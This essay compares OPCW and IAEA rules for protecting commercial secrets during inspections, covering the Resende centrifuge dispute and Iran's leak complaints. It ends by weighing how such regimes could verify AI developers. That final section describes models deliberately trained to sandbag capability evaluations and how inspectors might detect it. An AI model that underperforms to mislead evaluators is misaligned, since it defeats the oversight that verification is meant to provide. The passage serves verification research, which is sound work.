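Under the OPCW policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, regardless of intent or harm. An inspector who described the flow diagram to a competitor of the company would commit one. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation even if nobody learns anything. The policy also covers misuse of information for private gain.

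The Director-General must investigate if there is sufficient indication of a violation or if a member state alleges a breach. He first checks whether the evidence, if true, could support the allegation. If it could, the OPCW imposes interim restrictions on a serving employee under suspicion, who may lose access to certain information or, in a serious case, be suspended. Investigators can examine records, interview staff and consult company representatives nominated by a state. The people directly involved receive the full report, and other states can ask for a version without the confidential details. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report.

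Each staff member signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW Annex also forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, and this ban has no end date. But after those five years, former staff are no longer bound by a personal agreement that a court could readily apply. Five years may be too short for a chemical process that stays valuable for decades.

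Serving staff face disciplinary measures. The Director-General can censure former staff, bar them from working for the OPCW again or take away financial entitlements such as those from its Provident Fund. A former inspector who has sold a valuable process might accept these penalties. Prosecution is a stronger threat, but inspectors have legal immunity for their official work and can keep it after they leave. The Director-General may waive this immunity only if an individual was responsible for a serious breach that caused damage. A member state with jurisdiction should then start legal proceedings. If the former inspector lives in a country outside the treaty, the Director-General can only seek approval to encourage that country to act.

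Disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality go to the Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve two-year terms in a personal capacity. States nominate them for expertise in fields such as the chemical industry, data security and international law. A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can ask the Commission to meet. The Commission tries mediation first and, if that fails, writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to accept one.

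The Annex also provides that the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff. Even if investigators establish who leaked the diagram and to whom, the OPCW does not owe the company compensation. The policy leaves compensation to national law and to any separate agreements between the OPCW and its members.

### What the breach record could show

The Director-General reports to the Conference every year on how staff have handled confidential information. The report should estimate how many confidential items the OPCW received, produced and distributed, and state how many clearances it granted. It should also cover any lost material, alleged breaches, investigations and their consequences. The Confidentiality Commission reports separately on the kinds of dispute it has considered and how many it resolved by mediation or arbitration.

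Evidence of how often staff have broken these rules, or how often states have used the Commission, has to come from the annual reports, because the rules alone don't show whether the OPCW's record is good or poor. Even a long run of reports without a breach would be ambiguous. If a competitor's plant became more efficient after a leak, its engineers could plausibly claim the credit, and the company that lost its process might never suspect an inspector. The number of investigations would also be useful, because a body that never opens one may be careful or may not be looking. The policy does require a separate internal oversight office to audit confidentiality, which gives the OPCW a way to find violations that no state has reported.

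### Why a company needs its government

At almost every step so far, the right to object belongs to the state. The state marks the diagram, consents to its release, alleges a breach and brings a case to the Commission, and the company has no right of its own to do any of these. The company's representatives take part in consultations about access to the plant, but a confidential document has to reach the OPCW through an official representative of the state.

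The arrangement works well while a company and its government have the same interests. But the government might decline to accuse the OPCW of a leak because it wants the organisation's support in another dispute, or because the company is small and the leak is hard to prove. It might also agree to release information that the company would have kept secret. In these cases, the company has only whatever protection its national law provides.

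A company's own government can also leak its information, since officials collect the data before sending it to The Hague. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, warned that countries with laws on public access to government records could lose valuable information unless those laws exempted it. They suggested that officials should postpone disclosure until the company had explained why the material was confidential, and that the company might then be able to appeal, possibly to a court. Penalties for officials who wrongly disclosed such information varied widely between countries at the time, with maximum prison terms of two years in Britain and ten in South Africa.

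### How American law filled the gap

The United States gave companies their own rights in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, defines confidential business information as trade secrets and other privileged and confidential commercial or financial information. The definition lists plant design, technology and operating methods, so it would cover the flow diagram.

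Under *Confidential Business Information*, the rules set out by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a plant that wants this protection must identify its confidential information to the Host Team, the American officials who accompany the inspectors. The officials can then arrange the right marking. US policy is to designate such information as Protected or Highly Protected when inspectors receive it. The plant may cover or remove confidential items that the Host Team considers unnecessary for the inspection. The government negotiates the plant's facility agreement, but the U.S. Code lets the company observe the negotiations as far as the treaty and practical considerations allow. The agreement must list which records, computers and equipment are open to inspection and which are not.

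The act also limits which American officials may attend. According to the text of the law on CustomsMobile, an FBI agent accompanies every inspection, but employees of the environmental and workplace safety regulators may not attend. A company can therefore let inspectors into its plant without also letting in those regulators.

Once the government has the information, the U.S. Code exempts it from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Congressional committees can still obtain it, as can agencies that enforce the law. The government may publish it if it decides that disclosure is in the national interest. It must first give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, but it can skip the notice for reasons of national security or law enforcement. An official who knowingly and wilfully discloses protected information faces up to five years in prison. The statute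 extends this rule to OPCW staff, but Tanzman and Kellman point out that they could be punished only if their immunity were waived.

Because the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, American law allows a company to sue the United States instead. If an inspector's conduct amounts to a taking of property, the company can bring a claim in the Court of Federal Claims. It must first give the government a year's notice, during which officials pursue the diplomatic and other remedies they consider appropriate. The company can also sue for damages over other wrongful acts by inspectors, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity in either kind of case.

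Because leaks are hard to trace, the company and the government share the burden of proof in a taking case. The company first has to present enough evidence to support a finding that OPCW staff disclosed or took its information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim. Among other factors, the court considers the value of the information and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. A competitor's sudden adoption of the same process could help the company's case, although it would not show that an inspector was responsible.

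The company may also sue the foreign competitor for acquiring, receiving or using its property without authorisation as a result of an inspector's wrongful act. In xAI's suit against OpenAI, receipt alone was not enough. The company might avoid that problem here because the U.S. Code lists receipt as well as use, but it would still have to connect the receipt to the inspector's wrongdoing.

The US government has ways to recover what it pays. Foreign inspectors whose actions made the United States liable face at least ten years of sanctions, as do foreign companies that knowingly encouraged the leak. Foreign governments that knowingly encouraged it face at least five years. The sanctions include blocking the assets of individuals and companies and ending most aid to governments. The President can suspend sanctions if the offender pays full compensation, and can waive sanctions on a country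 for national security reasons. American officials must also refuse visas to current or former OPCW staff whose wilful leaks made the United States liable.

These provisions give the government mixed motives. Only a state can compel an OPCW investigation, so the company needs the government to request one, but the findings could help the company win its case against the government. This conflict is less serious if the government might recover the money abroad, particularly from a rich foreign competitor. That prospect helps little if the only known culprit is a former inspector with few assets.

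American law also restricts samples. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* bars inspectors' samples taken in the United States from going to a laboratory outside American territory, and it lets the plant's owner or operator decide who takes them. A sample from the thiodiglycol line could reveal impurities characteristic of the company's process, so the rule closes off one way for that information to reach a foreign competitor. But the OPCW's own procedures provide for sending samples to laboratories it has designated, which work under secrecy agreements and later destroy or return the samples. Under the American rule, other states have to accept an analysis done on the territory of the inspected state. If that state were under suspicion, its rivals would have reason to doubt the result, and they could demand the same restriction for samples from their own plants.

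## How nuclear safeguards protect company information

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting nuclear plants decades before the OPCW opened, but its published rules on secrecy are much shorter. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards. A state that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept them on all its peaceful nuclear activities, as the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains. The safeguards agreements these states sign follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, so companies in very different countries rely on the same few paragraphs to protect their information.

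Much of the work in nuclear safeguards is bookkeeping. A plant reports how much uranium or plutonium came in, went out and stayed on site, and inspectors check the figures with their own measurements. Under the IAEA model, the technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for in each area, with limits of accuracy. A competitor could learn very little from that amount about how the plant works. But inspectors can trust it only if they know that no material moves through pipes they have never seen, and the operator may have commercial reasons not to show them those pipes.

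### Who may learn a company's secrets

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the Agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns through its work. It also forbids the Agency to publish anything it obtains under the agreement, or to pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. The Agency may give specific information to the Board of Governors, the committee of member states that oversees the Agency, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only to the extent that the Agency's work requires. The Board may also decide to publish summarised information about nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree.

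The ban covers everything the Agency learns under the agreement, so it protects a drawing without anyone having to show that the drawing has commercial value. The exception for the Board is riskier for companies, because the Board's delegates represent governments, some of which own or support nuclear companies. If a report to the Board describes how fast a plant enriches uranium, a rival company's government can read it. Paragraph 5 does not specify who decides how much detail the Board needs.

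Other paragraphs of the model limit what inspectors learn. The Agency may require only the minimum information it needs. Each inspector needs the state's consent, so a government could reject one who used to work for a competitor. The Board can act if repeated refusals impede inspections. If an inspection causes damage, the state and the Agency settle any claim between them under international law, and the company that suffered the damage has no claim of its own under the agreement.

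The IAEA's founding Statute also forbids the Director General and staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. Under the staff regulations, they may not use such information for private advantage or publish anything based on it without written approval, and these duties continue after they leave. Iran collected many of the Agency's secrecy rules in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

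In the 1990s, after discoveries in Iraq and elsewhere, states negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors broader access to information and places. Under the "managed access" provisions of Article 7, a state can ask to limit what inspectors see in order to meet safety or physical protection needs, keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information". These limits must not prevent the Agency from giving credible assurance that the site holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Article 14 extends the protection of commercial information to the Agency's data transmissions.

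Article 15 requires the Agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, which must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for alleged breaches. The Board endorsed such a regime in March 1997 and later adopted a supplement that a group of experts had reviewed. According to the letter in the IAEA circular, a state can ask the Agency to classify a particular document as safeguards confidential, and the Agency may not declassify it without that state's consent. The wording barely changes from one country to another. The UK's protocol (UK government, 2018) has the same preamble as Iran's on this point, except that it adds "technological" secrets to the commercial and industrial ones.

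### Documents that stay in the company's own country

INFCIRC/153 also lets a state ask the Agency to examine, on the state's own premises, any design information the state regards as particularly sensitive. The state then does not have to send the information to Vienna, provided that inspectors can readily return to examine it again.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, normally forwards their safeguards information to the IAEA. Under a 1980 rule, *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a licensee can ask the NRC not to send sensitive material that the company customarily holds in confidence. The licensee must make the request when it submits the material, identify the document or passage, and give its reasons in full. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the United States'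 promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and takes into account the IAEA's own duty of secrecy. If the NRC grants the request, it chooses a place where inspectors can read the document.

Suppose a fuel manufacturer submits a 200-page design file, six pages of which describe an unusual welding process. Those six pages could stay in an office in the United States while the rest go to headquarters in Vienna. Inspectors could return to the office to reread them, but could not compare them side by side with drawings held in Vienna or show them to a colleague who has not made the trip. No copy of the six pages could leak from Vienna, though the company would still depend on the discretion of the inspectors who read them.

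Under the same rule, a company that has persuaded the Commission to withhold a document from the public must make a specific request if it also wants the document kept in the country and out of the IAEA's files. The rule's final paragraph lets the Commission bar the IAEA from examining certain information at all, where the safeguards agreements allow it.

### Entry to the centrifuge halls

Reading rooms work for documents, but an inspector sometimes has to look at the equipment itself. At uranium enrichment plants, disagreement over such access delayed a common inspection method for more than a decade.

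Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3% to 5%, and bombs 90% or more. A gas centrifuge is a rapidly spinning cylinder of uranium gas in which the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving gas slightly richer in uranium-235 near the middle. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects and runs them.

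Inspectors at a centrifuge enrichment plant want to see the pipes, while the operator mostly wants to hide the centrifuges, because the design of the rotor and its bearings largely determines how cheaply the plant can enrich uranium. Governments also want to keep visitors out, because a stolen design could help another country build its own plant. Centrifuge designs are therefore both trade secrets and hazardous information, and governments often classify them as state secrets.

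In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the American national laboratory PNNL, an IAEA official describes an early clash over access to the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. Inspectors asked to go in and were refused. They could work outside, but he thought that gave them no basis for assuring anyone that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it to higher levels.

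In November 1980, six countries that held centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to resolve the problem. They were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) presents the method the participants settled on after two and a half years.

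Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, which enriched uranium through a joint company, Urenco, tried to take a common position in the talks. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used released government papers to show that they struggled throughout the first year to agree on one, and sometimes failed. By late 1981 London and Bonn feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectorates over Almelo. Walker accepts that the partnership slowed the work, but he thinks that joint ownership of the technology and the method that emerged did more to limit the spread of weapons than a quick Dutch settlement would have.

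Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, describe the negotiators' choice between inspection inside and outside the cascade hall. They wrote for one of the project's working teams and used a planned American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, as their example. An inspector inside the hall might notice an undeclared point for feeding uranium in or drawing it off, a hidden store of enriched or waste material, or pipework changes that would allow enrichment to weapons grade. An inspector outside could follow the declared uranium in and out of the building but would have much more trouble detecting an undeclared flow.

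Gordon and colleagues considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes, and kept 84 as practicable. They drew up 14 preliminary strategies from these and reduced them to ten examples for closer study. Some would have limited the inspectors' presence. In one, plant staff could replace sealed parts of fixed radiation monitors while inspectors checked the signals from elsewhere. In another, staff would carry a sealed portable instrument through the hall while the inspector waited outside. The inspector would then need a reliable way to confirm where the instrument had been and whether staff had used it properly. Gordon and colleagues call this the most technologically difficult approach and doubt that it is practicable. None of the ten strategies had yet proved effective.

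The project concluded on 4 February 1983 that inspectors should enter the cascade halls. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, a conference paper on radiation measurements, the agreed method combined work outside the halls with "limited frequency unannounced access" to them. The participants judged that this would meet the Agency's aims and minimise the risk of revealing sensitive information.

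Inspections were unannounced so that an operator making weapons-grade uranium could not restore the declared pipework beforehand. Keeping them infrequent limited how much inspectors learned about the technology beyond what they needed. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions a two-hour interval before access in which an operator could shield sensitive parts. That is enough time to cover a machine, but probably not to disconnect a cascade and remove the evidence of what it had been making.

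Once inside, inspectors could look at the layout of the cascades and use radiation measurements to check whether the uranium was more enriched than the operator had declared. They could not see the inner workings of the centrifuges, and they did not verify how much separation each one could perform. Critics cited by Squassoni and Fite regard this lack of verification as serious, because an operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the surplus to make undeclared low-enriched uranium. The gap is hard to close without revealing commercially sensitive information, because inspectors need to know the performance of a single machine to work out the most a plant could produce, and that figure is among the first things a competitor would want to know.

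The method was also meant to apply equally to every holder of the technology. This made it easier to accept commercially, because a company that opened its halls knew that its rivals would have to open theirs. Britain and the United States committed to it too, although as nuclear-weapon states they had no NPT duty to accept inspections. Later changes still met resistance. In the 1990s European legislators leaked a memorandum by Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, that described the Agency's trouble using new verification equipment at Urenco plants.

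### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil, which had not taken part in the Hexapartite project, tested in 2004 how much of a centrifuge hall a state could hide. A state-owned company was finishing an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges designed by the navy. When inspectors arrived in April, Brazil hid many of the components from them. The inspectors could stay nearby and watch uranium arrive and leave, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*.

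The Brazilian government said it was protecting an invention. According to MercoPress' *Nuclear plant inspectors in Brazil* (2004), science minister Eduardo Campos claimed that an electromagnetic device made Brazilian centrifuges 30% more efficient, and that the country had spent over a billion dollars developing its enrichment technology. Squassoni and Fite trace the efficiency claim to a design with two magnetic bearings instead of one. Some critics replied that Urenco had tried this arrangement and dropped it as inefficient. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because keeping the design secret also kept them from seeing how well it performed.

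The Agency at first wanted full visual access. Its spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, said inspectors needed to see the centrifuges to be "absolutely sure" that nothing could be diverted. By October the Agency had stopped asking for unrestricted access. Brazil announced on 18 October that inspectors would see the pipes and valves while panels, reportedly about two metres high, hid the rest. Three inspectors came the next day. According to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004), they were to compare the plant with the design information Brazil had supplied and decide whether the restrictions would impede their work.

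Inspectors returned on 16 November. Nine days later Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, announced an agreement in principle that he said would permit "credible inspections" and still protect Brazil's commercial interests (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005). Neither side published the details at the time. Squassoni and Fite infer from trade press reports that Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first module but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The plan also called for extra seals, cameras or similar measures where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. Brazil formally opened the plant in May 2006 (Morrison, *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*).

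The sharpest criticism came from Palmer and Milhollin (2004), in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, three days after the October visit. They argued that Iran, which was planning thousands of centrifuges, could demand whatever Brazil obtained, because the NPT gave no legal ground for treating the two countries differently. Brazil also had a precedent in its favour. The IAEA had for years let the navy shield centrifuges at a pilot plant, and Brazil could now ask why inspectors needed more access at a larger one. Palmer and Milhollin answered that inspectors who cannot see the centrifuges can only compare the uranium going in with the uranium coming out, and judge whether the missing uranium could plausibly be held up in the equipment. The amount held up was fairly small at the pilot plant, which had few centrifuges, but could be considerable at Resende.

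Palmer and Milhollin also described how hiding the centrifuges behind a screen could help Brazil cheat. It could feed them from a hidden supply of uranium and understate their efficiency. The accounts for the declared uranium would balance, and the extra enriched uranium would go unrecorded. Palmer and Milhollin doubted that Brazil was really worried about industrial espionage, because the Agency had a long history of keeping commercial secrets. They suspected that Brazil was hiding the origin of its design, because a German specialist accused of selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq had turned up in Brazil. This was an inference from circumstances, and they conceded that there was little evidence that Brazil wanted a bomb.

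In April, Brazil's foreign ministry had responded to comparisons with Iran in the American press. Its note, published by Agência Brasil (2004), called it unacceptable to compare Brazil with countries recently caught in secret or undeclared nuclear activities. The ministry said that safeguards had to control the uranium effectively and protect technological secrets. It added that ABACC, the inspectorate Brazil runs with Argentina, had already accepted the procedures Brazil proposed. In Agência Brasil's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004), Campos argued that every country protects its technology. The US government also supported Brazil. Secretary of State Colin Powell did not expect the arrangement to give Iran or North Korea any additional leverage.

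Brazil's good record since 1990 was a reason to believe its declarations, but it does not answer the legal objection, because safeguards rules apply equally to trusted and distrusted states. The terms of the compromise answer it better. A country that cited Resende as a precedent would have to show its pipes and valves, accept extra surveillance where the gas enters and leaves, and, if Squassoni and Fite's account is right, redesign its later machines to need less covering. Showing the pipes would make it harder to connect a hidden uranium supply of the kind Palmer and Milhollin feared. Outsiders could not tell how much harder, because they did not know what the panels still covered.

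The quarrel also affected what Brazil would accept next. Foreign Minister Celso Amorim said Brazil would delay signing the Additional Protocol because it did not want to reveal its technological advances (Marra 2004, *Amorim*). The protocol's managed-access article is meant to address that worry, but Brazil evidently did not find it sufficient.

### Iran's complaints about leaks

Iran's main complaint is about what happens to information after the Agency has it, whereas the fear at Resende was about what inspectors might see. In 2005 Iran objected that Western media always obtained the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met to discuss them. In its 2021 letter it said the problem had grown worse and explained how it thought the leaks occurred.

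According to the letter in the IAEA circular, the reports go on GovAtom, a restricted website that more than 1,000 users from all the member states can access, including people who have left their diplomatic missions. Iran argued that only Board members should receive the reports. It also objected to the level of detail. Its arrangements with the IAEA let the agency publish amounts of nuclear material in broad units and a list of the facilities that hold it, but the reports gave quantities in grams and described how plants were built and run. Iran also maintained that the Board could not release a report without Iran's agreement.

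Paragraph 5 lends this last argument some support, since even summarised information needs the consent of the states concerned. The demand for less detail is weaker, because a Board that has to judge whether a state is complying needs more than a list of buildings. For example, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a leaked report said that Iran had substantially changed a connection between two centrifuge cascades at its Fordow plant without telling the Agency first. Inspectors enter the hall to check a cascade's pipework, and a report that left it out would have omitted the finding.

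Confidential IAEA reports clearly do leak, because journalists publish their contents, but it is much less clear who leaks them. Many governments receive each report, and some have an interest in making it public. Iran's envoy to the IAEA vowed legal action over one leak and held the agency primarily responsible for protecting the information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in Tehran in 2023 that the leaks frustrated him too, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023). On another occasion, the IAEA denied leaking parts of Iran's first declaration under the Additional Protocol.

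Iran's proposed remedies included a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's and a section on secrecy in the IAEA's annual report. The comparison with the OPCW is fair, because it publishes far more about how it handles secrets, including its classification levels and the steps of an investigation. The IAEA's best-known texts set out the duties but leave most of the procedure to Board documents, so a company would find it harder to learn who can open its file or what happens after an alleged breach. The IAEA's rules are more generous to those inspected in one respect, since INFCIRC/153 leaves a state free to claim damages from the Agency, while the OPCW's Annex excludes liability. Neither a commission nor a better classification system would stop a delegate from showing a report to a journalist.

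The dispute became far more dangerous in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Days before the war, Grossi had accused Iran of spying on the Agency. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) says he cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed confidential IAEA documents some years earlier. After the attacks, Iran accused the Agency of giving Israel information to help it choose targets. Grossi called these accusations "lies", The Jerusalem Post reported. Iran was still making them on 5 November 2026, when its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran*, which cites no evidence for the charge.

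Iran also objects to Grossi's own public remarks. In March 2026 he said in Washington that Iran had a new enrichment facility in an underground complex at Isfahan, and that inspectors had not yet visited it. Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks* reports that Iran's mission in Vienna called his comments on the location of its nuclear material "deeply troubling". Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams Grossi's remarks as violation of safeguards deal* reports the mission's claim that he breached both the safeguards agreement and the Statute. Grossi could reply that the Agency has to explain what it is unable to check, especially since the Board can find that the Agency cannot verify a state's compliance. But for a country under threat of air strikes, a plant's location is more sensitive than any industrial process inside it.

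In November 2026 Iran wrote to the Agency again, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran stressed that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit what the inspectors know. A confidential IAEA report mentioning the letter went to member states on 13 November. By that day the Associated Press had seen the report, which it described in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Two days later an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman called such leaks a structural and intentional flaw in the Agency's management, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

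## Whether these two systems can be applied to AI developers

Nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly check material, for example by weighing uranium, analysing a sample or following a pipe, and the company can usually keep its process secret while they do. Inspectors judging whether Firm A's model has reached 80% reliability would have no such material to check. They may need to know how Firm A trained the model, which the company wants to hide.

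The contrast holds for much of nuclear safeguards. Many of the 24 tools that Krawec (2026) examined in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, which the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes, rely on measuring nuclear material. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the question for AI shifts from "is this substance present?" to "is this capability dangerous?" In the Firm A example, though, the states settled what counts as dangerous when they chose the trigger, so inspectors only have to measure a score. Nuclear inspectors also occasionally face questions about capability, such as how much uranium a centrifuge can enrich, which the Hexapartite method left unverified.

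A deeper difference is that amounts of uranium have to balance across records, so a false figure in one place tends to produce a gap in another. But if Firm A reports a score of 60% for a model that could score 90%, that need not create a discrepancy in any other figure. The finding body therefore needs other evidence to check a low score, and most of the possible sources are records of how Firm A built the model.

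### When testing the model is enough

Inspectors need little other evidence to accept a high score. If the model completes 85% of a set of tasks that Firm A has never seen, they do not need to know its architecture or training data. They must still make sure that no engineer or second model is helping it, which they can do by disconnecting the test machines from the network.

Low scores are harder to interpret, because the test may have been set up poorly or the model may have been trained to do badly. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. Inspectors can investigate a low score without reading any trade secrets by bringing their own tools, allowing more attempts, or briefly training a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the score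 then rises only from 55% to 58%, the model probably lacks the ability, but if it rises to 88%, the model probably had most of the ability all along.

Even testing a model requires some inside knowledge, because inspectors who don't know what tools and instructions it normally runs with may accidentally make it perform poorly. Testing one model also can't show that Firm A has no better one. To check for that, the inspectors need the list of saved copies and the compute records, which might reveal a long training run that produced no declared model.

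The finding body also needs to know more when a model is closer to the trigger. If a model trained with modest compute scored 20%, that would hardly justify reading the training method, while a score of 76% might. The finding body could therefore ask for secrets in stages. It would start with a test and ask for the method only if the result was close to the trigger or unexpected for the amount of compute used in training.

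Inspectors need to run the model's weights but don't need to take them away, and examining them would add little at any stage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, concludes that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings cannot reliably verify those workings to other parties.

### Why transparency can defeat an agreement

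States have often refused inspections even when both sides would have gained from a deal. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they refuse because what inspectors see when confirming compliance may also help an attack. An agreement must therefore be transparent enough to deter cheating, but not so transparent that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The paper rejects fear of cheating as the explanation, because a state could open its territory and prove that it was complying.

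Their model makes the first requirement exact. Leaving out the discount on future gains, suppose a state can cheat at cost *k*. In any one period its attempt succeeds with probability λ and brings it a gain *G*, compared with being caught and punished. Success is always visible, and a failed attempt is detected with probability τ. The most the cheat can lose is *S*, the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. An agreement can deter cheating if

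*S* × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

With invented values of *S* = 20, λ = 0.1, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, an attempt to cheat is worth 5, and the condition holds once τ reaches one in six. Monitoring can therefore work even when it is far from perfect. The second requirement puts an upper limit on τ, because closer monitoring reveals more that would be useful in a war. If that limit were one in ten in this example, no level of inspection would satisfy both states.

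Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

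The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a more encouraging example. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. Its negotiators later devised a sensor for a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. A test that reports only whether a model scores above 80% would work similarly.

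Commercial loss fits this argument only in part. If State Y learned how Firm A filters its data, Firm B might win some of Firm A's customers, but State Y would have no new reason to break the agreement. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to carry few security risks at civilian firms' sites that play no part in defence. In their model, a leak to Firm B would be a cost of monitoring, which State X would weigh against *S*. They leave such costs out because an inspectorate's budget is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming. That assumption is less safe for AI, since a stolen training method could cost Firm A more than the whole inspectorate costs to run. But State X can compensate a company for its loss, or decide that the agreement is worth it, and neither option is available for a rival's temptation to attack.

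This is reassuring only if the secrets are purely commercial, but a better training method would also improve military models. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 weapons technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and economies rely on them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not widely used, so intrusive inspections exposed little else. States have reached almost no arms control agreements on technologies whose uses are both hard to tell apart and widespread, such as drones and cyber weapons. Frontier AI seems to have both properties, which would put it in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

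A training trigger applies to a capability regardless of who uses it, so inspectors need not sort civilian models from military ones. The risk of exposing other secrets remains, particularly if Firm A does defence work on the same machines.

### The biological weapons protocol

Concern for company secrets has already helped to defeat one inspection agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification provisions, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it. He warned in his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), that the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

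Mahley worried mainly that inspectors could infer confidential business information from what they saw. A plant's overall capacity reveals the size of its market and its likely profits, and an ordinary-looking arrangement of equipment may be what makes the plant efficient. A company would have to cover a great deal and still could not be sure what inspectors had inferred from the rest. Covering things also looks suspicious. A competitor could make a false accusation that the company could refute only by revealing its secrets, and the refutation might come too late to prevent the damage. Firm A would have the same problems, because its compute figure is as revealing as a plant's capacity, and refusing to show a training method looks much like hiding a capability.

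The protocol's secrecy rules were not obviously weak. Under the draft reproduced in *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims 2000), the new organisation could have requested only necessary information and would have been bound by the level of secrecy that a state chose. Its staff would have signed secrecy agreements with no time limit. Most of the text was settled. Only four sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, remained in the article and six in its annex. The rules resembled those the United States had accepted for its chemical plants.

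The two systems differed in how much inspections were expected to achieve. Chemical precursor plants are fairly few and recognisable, so the OPCW can require states to declare them all and inspect them repeatedly. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant biological facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. Inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random selection of these facilities. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information. If an inspection is expected to find nothing, even a small risk to trade secrets is a reason to refuse it.

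Not everyone accepted that the risk was so large. Before the rejection, an Arms Control Association article called the compromise text generous to the United States on every point Washington had considered critical. According to Mahley, another delegation wanted to delete all references to company information because it concerned only a few advanced countries.

The talks might have collapsed even without the American decision. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that an impasse was coming because the negotiators needed consensus and several wanted incompatible things. Russia proposed quantities of germs below which a facility would be presumed innocent, and Iran led an effort to dismantle export controls. Ward is defending Washington against the charge that it was solely to blame, so his account is partisan. But he documents these demands in enough detail to rule out trade secrets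 as the only cause.

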